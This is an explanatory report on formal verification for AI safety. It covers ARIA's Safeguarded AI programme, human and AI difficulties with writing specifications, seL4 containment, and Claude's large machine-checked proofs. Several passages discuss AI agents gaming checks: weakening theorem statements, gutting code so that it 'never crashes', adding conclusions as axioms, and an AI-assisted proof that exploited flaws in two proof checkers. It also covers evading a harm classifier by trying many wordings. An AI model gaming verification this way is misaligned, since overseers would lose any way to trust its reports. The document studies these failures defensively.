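Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature is useful if the limit is correct, even though it doesn't predict the temperature. The tank's certificate likewise needed only a limit on the chance of rain, not a weather forecast. This meets the objection that the rules must be complete, but it doesn't explain how anyone can establish that the limits are right.

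DNA synthesis is a concrete example of the dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that could verify, for each genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar objection to an earlier proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, saying the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

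Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark meant for a biological safety board to approve a list of sequences, and for the proof to show only that the synthesiser makes nothing outside that list. He says they never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. The board would make that biological judgment, so the proof would not have to cover it.

Ammann wants to keep some biology in the proof. To show that a virus can't infect people, she says, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. Because the model is conservative, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only sequences that get into cells this way. Dickson points out that someone could also use gene-editing tools to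 insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, a route that a valid proof based on Ammann's test would miss.

People are harder to model than viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model list a set of ways each person might behave, and that the verifier check that the specification holds for all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough. But if the tank's operator might do anything, including opening the inflow fully, no pump setting will pass. The modeller has to rule out some behaviour to get a useful result, and an AI system that can influence people may cause the behaviour the modeller ruled out.

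### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use, and he values formal verification as one method among several. He agrees that a verifier could prove an AI system safe relative to a world model and a specification, but he thinks this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers study the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't cause harm.

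Dalrymple, Tegmark and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Their framework lets other people examine these beliefs. This helps a regulator, who can dispute a stated limit on rainfall more easily than an assumption hidden in a training set. It helps less if the world model is so large that only the people who built it understand it. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also produces written assumptions, but it doesn't prove that safety follows from them.

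They also argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would require a world predictable enough to model accurately. But this doesn't show that people could read or audit such a model.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, and says this is why the framework checks outputs instead of weights. She also accepts that the framework has limits, and says it suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic effects don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

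In a later exchange, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann replied that many narrow applications could together protect a great deal, especially if they secured the infrastructure that a hostile AI system or person might attack. Omohundro goes further and regards any complex system without a proof of safety as probably unsafe, because he expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness. His argument is a reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make them easier to obtain.

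A gatekeeper also protects only those who use it. Hatfield-Dodds notes that anyone can make a question-answering AI system act by repeatedly asking it what to do next and sending the answers to a robot. Omohundro would therefore build the checks into the equipment, so that a DNA synthesiser or a power station rejects uncertified commands from any source. That would work without every AI developer's cooperation, but somebody would have to replace or adapt the equipment.

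The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson sees good evidence that it can help with proofs, but much less that it can help write the world models and specifications, which he considers harder. He expects only superhuman AI to be of major help there, and thinks that would come too late. Ammann expects assistants for mathematical modelling to develop much as coding assistants did, suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising cases that the modellers overlooked. She cites AI's success rate on a set of formal mathematics problems, which rose from 26% to 63% within a year. That is evidence that AI can help with proofs, which Dickson already accepts. To find out whether it can also help with world models, people would have to build them with AI and test them against reality.

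### The £59 million programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to test these ideas. David Dalrymple, who wrote the framework's first draft with Joar Skalse, was the programme's first director. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

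| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | After the changes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates | A broader toolkit, designed for large numbers of AI agents |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit body to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Applications | Gatekeepers in domains such as energy networks and clinical trials | Cybersecurity first |

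ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on the theory behind the tools. ARIA also offered £14.2 million to software teams to build those tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected no team. Each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the needed skills without special training. He also proposed a new demonstration, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections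 that power grids and water systems now use.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of the applications outside cybersecurity, but allowed the existing first-phase projects to finish. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general chat service. That plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA says that progress had falsified this hypothesis.

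Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in the second thesis in May 2026. She writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it, and she wants AI to close that gap. As an example of the pace, she cites a model that reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

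### What the toolkit is supposed to do

The toolkit has four parts. The theory projects are to define a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. ARIA describes the intended result as a single definition about as long as a dissertation. A specification in this language might require that an action raise the probability of harm by no more than a stated amount compared with doing nothing.

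The infrastructure is a database for models, specifications and proofs. It would store a theorem only after checking its proof, so every stored theorem would be true if the checker and its axioms are sound. Many AI agents could work on their own copies at once, try different lines of proof and merge the results. If two changes conflicted, the database would show which mathematical constraint they broke together, whereas ordinary version control shows only which lines of text differ.

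A third part covers how people work with these agents. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The tools should therefore reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases, help experts formalize what they know, and warn users when observations stop matching the world model. If this works, a small human team could supervise a much larger number of agents.

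The last part concerns institutions, including ways for the people affected by a system to decide which risks are acceptable, even when they disagree. It also covers how a regulator could accept another organisation's proof, and have good reason to believe it applies to the right system, without seeing confidential details.

In late 2026, ARIA still described the toolkit as something it was building and testing, though some components already exist. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, lists a graph database, a query language and a registry of data types that his company, HASH, has released, and says they closely match the programme's requirements. HASH leads the part on human interaction and receives ARIA funding, so his assessment is not independent. The company had also been building this technology for years, and the components don't yet form the toolkit that the thesis describes.

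The applications are at an earlier stage. HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now working with companies to test possible uses. In cybersecurity, ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The projects' targets range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written for ARIA, says the work will run in eight-week sprints so that teams can raise their ambitions as AI improves. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

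### Two readings of the pivot

On a favourable reading, ARIA responded sensibly to progress in general-purpose models. They were about to acquire the abilities it had set aside £18 million to develop, so it moved the money to tools that any such model could use. Cybersecurity gives quick results, and formally verified software had already withstood attacks in American military research. ARIA (2026) argues that reducing the number of ways into computer systems would let defenders concentrate their limited resources on the remaining threats. The second thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications.

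On a less favourable reading, the programme has narrowed to work that its critics never disputed. Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that he was broadly in favour of using AI to develop verified software, but that this was no substitute for work on AI safety. Dickson also expected verification to remain useful for code. They doubted guarantees about the physical world and about people, and ARIA postponed those applications. If powerful AI is openly available, a gatekeeper can still protect a particular pump or power station, but it can't control everything that such AI does elsewhere.

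ARIA's stated reasons are consistent with both readings. It changed course because AI advanced quickly and agreement on gatekeepers looked unlikely, not because a team had built a gatekeeper and seen it fail. But it cancelled the phase in which teams would have deployed AI in physical systems with quantitative guarantees, so the programme has yet to show that a frontier model can do valuable work in such systems under a bound an outsider would accept.

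## Who can check that a specification says the right thing?

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs but accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, wrong statements become the greater worry. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They have an interest in saying this because they work for Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software, but Ammann reached the same view at ARIA. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

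A valid proof of the wrong statement can do more harm than no proof. A hospital that believes its software has been proved safe may stop testing it and stop having staff watch it, precautions it would keep taking if it knew the software was unproved.

### Rules that a useless system obeys

Suppose a developer's specification is "the system refuses every harmful request". In logic, this becomes:

For every request *r*: Harmful(*r*) → Refuses(*r*)

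The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". A system that refuses everything satisfies this rule, because the rule doesn't cover harmless requests. The developer can fix this by replacing → with ↔, which means "exactly when", so that the system must also answer every harmless request.

Neither version defines "harmful". If the developer defines it with a list of 500 requests, the first version allows the system to answer harmful requests that aren't on the list, and the second requires it to.

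Experts can overlook the same kind of gap in ordinary software. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The correction was again to replace → with ↔.

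A specification can also guarantee nothing because it assumes something impossible. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave the AI translation tool Kimina the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Kimina's formal version made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, a theorem that a tank never overflows would be provable but worthless if it assumed that the drain was open and shut at the same time.

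### Can people read specifications?

Advocates of formal methods often say that people can read a specification even when they can't read the system. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. None of the 25 had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

They ran such a test with 62 adults. Each participant saw maps of a simple capture-the-flag game and formal rules for the blue team's movements, then had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win for blue (making the rules "valid"), some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would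 have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to answer "valid". Most of their answers were correct when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. This bias is especially bad in an auditor, whose job is to find the cases in which a rule permits harm.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 participants who knew the field were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred to see the rules in English, but neither the English version nor a decision tree significantly changed their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only obstacle.

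Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results in *STL*, a follow-up with 55 people and a similar game, by making participants show their work. To call a specification valid, participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed it, and to call it invalid, they had to draw one losing route. One group also had software that rejected any route that broke the rules. Average accuracy was 65%, but there were now only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Neither the drawing nor the software made a significant difference. The experiment may understate the software's benefit, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the participant had given up on drawing a permitted route.

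Writing specifications is harder than reading them. The research for *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a colloquium speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic and nobody in a partly trained audience noticed. The researchers asked students on a logic course, and researchers who already knew the logic, to translate short statements from English into temporal logic and from temporal logic into English.

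| Group | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". The formula "if the alarm sounds, the pump is on" applies only to the first moment, and it must begin with "always" to cover every later moment too. The word "until" also misled many readers. In this logic, "the valve stays shut until the alarm sounds" requires the alarm to sound eventually, and half of the 2021 students missed a requirement of this kind.

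None of these studies tested professional auditors on a system they knew well. Siu and colleagues suggest that training in finding violations may help more than training in writing rules. There is less evidence about other formal languages. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) only plans to test how well engineers read Lean specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Such ratings measure how accurate a specification seems, and the overconfidence of Siu's experts is a reason not to rely on those impressions.

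### How well AI systems write specifications

If people find specifications hard to write, AI systems might write them instead. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The AI system had to turn each problem into two formal conditions, one defining the valid inputs and one defining the correct outputs for each input. It could spend up to 75 minutes and $2.50 on each problem.

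The specification then had to pass hidden tests, on average more than 200 per problem. These checked that it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid or incorrect ones. Many of the tests came from the site's "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
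| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Some of the failures, especially among the last three models, were errors in the formal language, which can be detected automatically and immediately. Specifications that accept wrong answers are more dangerous. For example, if a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, a specification that requires only a position holding that number would let a verifier certify a program that returns the last position.

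The models often wrote wrong specifications for problems they could solve. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programs for 187 problems it had specified wrongly, and it wrote a correct program for 153 of them. All six models are from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The problems are also unusually clear, because a contest has to define the right answer for its contestants. Few safety requirements come with such a definition.

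Cornish and colleagues looked for translations that hide an error, as Kimina's did. They took steps from mathematical arguments, made a wrong version of each, and had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. An automated prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proved the translation of a wrong step, the AI system had silently corrected the mistake.

All four systems specially trained for translation often silently corrected errors, and the ones that translated correct steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models did it significantly less. The test finds only some unfaithful translations, so the true rates may be higher. Silent correction is a serious fault in a tool for auditors because it hides the errors they are looking for in a developer's safety argument.

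A translation can also be well formed but mean something different from the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of a textbook theorem about the maximum of a function. Lean accepts all three as meaningful statements, but only one is faithful. Another swaps "there is" and "for every", which is like changing "some pupil is at least as tall as every pupil" to "for every pupil, some pupil is at least as tall". The second sentence is trivially true because every pupil is as tall as themselves. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, although only 60.5% were faithful.

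They also describe a similar failure in a model of a system. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a real program, implements the Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

### Catching a wrong specification

Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because only the user knows what they want. Automated methods can still find the cases the user should think about.

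People may judge concrete examples better than formulas. A tool called TiCoder generates several programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, it may ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who says no shows that the result should contain no repeats. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool, up from 40% without it. These results may differ from Hurley's partly because TiCoder finds revealing examples for the user, while Hurley's participants had to find their own. The TiCoder study was small and concerned short programs.

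A tester can also change a known correct answer and see whether the specification rejects the changed version. For example, the elements shared by the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are 2 and 3. If the specification also accepts an empty list as the answer, it is too weak. Such checks exposed the flaw in the specification that experts had called strong. Across the whole collection, the checks also revealed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were self-contradictory.

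A tester can also check a specification by changing the program. If the tester lowers the limit in the household's payment program from 100 dollars to 50, the specification *s* ≤ 100 still holds, which shows that it never required the program to make payments the household can afford. If the tester raises the limit to 200, the proof fails, so the specification rules out overspending. When a changed program still passes, a person has to decide whether the change matters. MutDafny uses this method to assess specifications in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and *DafnyCert* (2026) also aims to certify how strong such specifications are.

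Two people or AI systems can also write specifications independently from the same description. A prover then tries to show that the two are equivalent or to find a case where they differ. If one specification accepts any position of the number 20 in a list and the other accepts only the first, the list 10, 20, 20 shows the difference. This doesn't help if both writers misunderstood the description in the same way, which is more likely if both are AI models with similar training.

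Asking an AI model whether a specification looks right is less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that had failed a test, it approved 49. Agarwal and colleagues also found that measured success fell as they added tests, so a specification that passes a few examples may still be wrong.

### When the specification sets a public risk

The user of a storm-water pump can say what the pump should do, but other people's homes flood if the tank overflows. A specification that allows a 0.1% chance of overflow sets how much risk those people bear, and no proof can show that 0.1% is the right number.

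Suppose three equally large groups of residents would accept limits of 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The median is 0.1% and the average is 1.7%, so using the average instead of the median permits 17 times as much risk. The third group could roughly double the average by claiming to accept 10%, but this wouldn't change the median. However, the median gives every resident equal weight, even if only the first group lives below the tank.

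Ammann's thesis lists this as an open problem. She asks how to ensure that the people affected by a specification inform the choice of acceptable risk and can regard that choice as legitimate. She wants processes in which different groups deliberate about risks and specifications, and mathematical methods of bargaining that work even when people's preferences are only partly known. One standard method, from John Nash, chooses the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. An option that leaves any group with no gain scores zero. But the result depends on what happens without an agreement, and a developer that is free to deploy anyway would be in a strong bargaining position.

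She also asks which institutions would let people contest a specification after deployment. Residents might accept 0.1% before a flood and reject it afterwards, or learn that the formula permits something they never discussed.

In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The rules were in ordinary English, so the public could read and dispute them, but nobody could prove that the model followed them.

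For the tank, by contrast, a machine can check the proof, but few residents could tell from the formula whether it expresses what they agreed on. Engineers could instead show them specific storms in which the rule permits an overflow and ask whether they accept each overflow.

### Properties with and without a definition

People can agree on a rule and still be unable to write it as a formula. Even rules that are easy to write exactly leave something out.

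| Property | Exact definition | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No message leaves this network | No data crosses any of the listed connections | A connection missing from the list, or a person who copies the message by hand |
| The reply doesn't reveal the password | The password's characters never appear in order | The password spelled backwards, or a hint |
| The chatbot gives the right bank balance | The figure it displays equals the one in the bank's records | A true figure in a misleading sentence |
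| The chatbot is honest | None | – |
| The reply does no harm | None | – |
| The chatbot doesn't manipulate people | None | – |

Manipulation is as hard to define as deception. A doctor who warns a smoker about cancer and a fraudster who threatens a pensioner with arrest both use fear to change a decision. Telling them apart requires knowing the facts and the speaker's intent, as with deception, and also whether the listener can still weigh the choice. People disagree about advertisements and political speeches that fall between these cases, so whoever writes the formula would have to settle disputes that are still open.

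Stating a bank balance correctly is one part of honesty that a developer can specify exactly. Developers can prove such properties one at a time, and each proof is useful if they claim no more than it shows. For example, a customer can understand the claim "our chatbot never misstates a balance", and an auditor can check it. It would be misleading to call the chatbot "provably honest" on the same evidence.

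Developers who have no definition of harm often use a classifier instead, a second network that scores replies for harm. A gatekeeper can provably block every reply the classifier flags, but it will not block harmful replies the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of harmful replies in a test. If an attacker tries 100 different wordings and the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one harmful reply gets through is 63%. With 500 wordings, it is more than 99%. The proof is still valid, because every flagged reply was blocked. Training the chatbot to avoid flagged replies may have a similar effect, since it rewards the chatbot for any harmful wording the classifier misses.

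Retraining the classifier also changes which replies count as "harmful", so an old proof about harmful replies no longer means the same thing. A person who receives dangerous advice can't use it to disprove the developer's theorem, because the classifier counts the advice as harmless.

A regulator could test the classifier by having people judge a random sample of the replies it passed. If they found no harmful replies, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the rate of harmful replies, but the regulator would again be relying on a test for the part of the claim that matters most.

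## How much of the software and hardware around AI can now be proved correct?

An AI model runs on ordinary software and hardware, including an operating system, network filters, the code that multiplies its weights, and chips. People designed these parts to do specific jobs, so formal verification applies to them directly. For example, "this program never reads memory belonging to another program" is easy to state exactly, though nobody can write "harmless" as a formula. Until 2026, the main obstacle was the amount of work verification took.

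### One kernel, 25 person-years

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and decides what other programs may do. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, gives its original size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, completed in 2009, covered 7,500 of the lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research and new tools.

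The original paper, *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code never does anything its abstract specification forbids. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct, so a faulty compiler could have turned the verified C into machine code that broke the specification, and the theorem would still have been true.

Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements its C code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proof now covers two types of processor, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V.

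Klein and colleagues also cover proofs about access control and information flow. Suppose program A has permission to write to one region of memory and program B to another. The access-control theorem implies that A can't change B's region without permission. The theorem assumes nothing about the code inside A, so it holds even if A contains an AI agent trying to get around the restriction. However, the information-flow proof doesn't cover timing, so two programs might still signal to each other by how long they keep the processor busy.

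seL4's *Fact Sheet* now counts 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009. That is the project's own count, but independent tests of another verified program point the same way. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. seL4 quotes a 2011 study that spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with randomly generated programs. The researchers found no case in which the development version produced wrong code, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

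The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, tested verified components against expert attackers. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), engineers rebuilt an unmanned helicopter's software on seL4. The attackers began with full control of an onboard Linux system that ran the camera, but could not reach the flight controls from there. Nobody had verified the Linux system, and the engineers needed proofs only about the boundary around it. The same approach might contain an AI model that nobody can verify.

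### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the proofs as part of a project with Theorem, a software verification company.

The researchers used existing tests rather than writing a specification for each library. The libraries' developers had written these tests for OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Each test comes with a harness, a short program that takes bytes and passes them to the library. A harness for a compression library might compress the bytes, decompress them and crash on purpose if the result differs from the original.

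Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory wrongly, so that such errors can't pass unnoticed.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement "this program never crashes" for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
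3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq, checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement about the patched program for Claude to prove.

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The theorem also covers every operating system response and memory arrangement that the models permit.

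Claude could have cheated in the last step by rewriting a library so that it did nothing and therefore never crashed. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

The pipeline produced proofs for 239 entry points, each with its own harness, and found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists a flaw in the widely used XML parser libexpat and an error that could make a program write outside its memory while decompressing a file. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions that random testing seldom reaches.

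A typical proof in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) has about 600,000 lines. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but an outsider does have to trust the harness, the generated statement, the models of the processor and of Linux, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on.

The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, that include all their library code in one file. They also concern RISC-V code in a simulated Linux environment. Most servers use other types of processor, and the proof doesn't apply to the different machine code produced by compiling the same library for those. A proof about a patched library also doesn't protect a company that still runs the old version.

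### One way of calling a library

Lim and colleagues object that each proof covers only the calls in its harness, while other programs may use the library differently. Their example is a small library that reads data in pieces. It should never return more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly checks each request against the total size of the data.

Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program makes two consecutive 40-byte reads. The first read is correct. Only 24 bytes are left for the second, but the library allows it because 40 is less than 64, and reads 16 bytes past the end. If the harness reads only once, the theorem that the harness never crashes is true, but the library still has the bug.

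Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs appeared in the harnesses. The figure was 58% for zlib, a widely used compression library, and 9.4% for the network library libpcap.

Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write broader harnesses, which interpret the input bytes as a sequence of calls, in any order the library's rules permit. These harnesses cover 89.3% of the functions on average, and they exposed new bugs in ordinary testing. But they are harder to prove, because the library's state carries over from one call to the next. In the example, the prover would need to show by induction that the reading position never passes the end of the data. The researchers have published the harnesses as challenges for others to prove.

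They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too long for people to review properly. This is a serious gap because encryption libraries are among the most important for protecting AI systems.

People can also write and control the specifications themselves and leave only the proofs to AI. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) did this for parts of another compression library in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. The agents proved that these parts use memory safely and, under stated conditions, return the right results. This is a stronger guarantee than "never crashes", but one component took 1,595 agent sessions.

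Even a fully verified program depends on unverified code around it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing a compression program written and verified in Lean. In 105 million runs, the tester found no memory errors in the program's own code, but did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

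### Proofs that no one has read

The largest proofs in mathematics have grown just as quickly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of the four-colour theorem, an early landmark, at about 60,000 lines.

| Proof | Lines | Proof assistant | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 2005 | 60,000 | Rocq | People |
| seL4, 2009 | 200,000 | Isabelle | People |
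| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | 13 million | Lean | Claude |
| Riemann Hypothesis, 2026 | About 17 million | Lean | A mathematician with Claude |
| 123 software libraries, 2026 | 180 million | Rocq | Claude |

Line counts show how much material the checkers can handle, but they are only a rough guide to difficulty, because AI systems may write much longer proofs than people would.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so Claude's task was to translate known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after switching to a platform that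 stored each intermediate theorem separately and recorded the dependencies between them.

The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no known proof to translate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he said was a proof in Lean. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had checked the code on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks.

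Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, calls the road to real understanding "long and difficult" in the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

People checking such a proof still have to confirm that it proves the right statement from acceptable assumptions. An AI system could, for example, add the conclusion as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Anthropic reports that the proof of Fermat's theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate program compared the statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

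Not everyone takes these precautions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs such tests before anyone relies on it, and reports that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that software is harder to verify than mathematics partly because it seldom has a short, settled statement of what must be proved. By contrast, the statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line and has been settled for centuries. The Anthropic and Theorem study avoided this problem by specifying only that the harness must never crash.

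### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, an invalid proof got past two proof checkers, seven months after Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, someone could have used the same flaw to certify any theorem, including one stating that a dangerous system was safe.

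*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. De Moura's team had a fix ready within an hour of the report. The flaw was in the kernel's code, not in the logical rules it is supposed to apply.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean written in another programming language. Nanoda performed the check that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated flaw, which its developers had corrected just before. The disproof was designed to exploit both flaws, using an expression that Lean never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's flaw. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean because its author had copied the design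 of that part.

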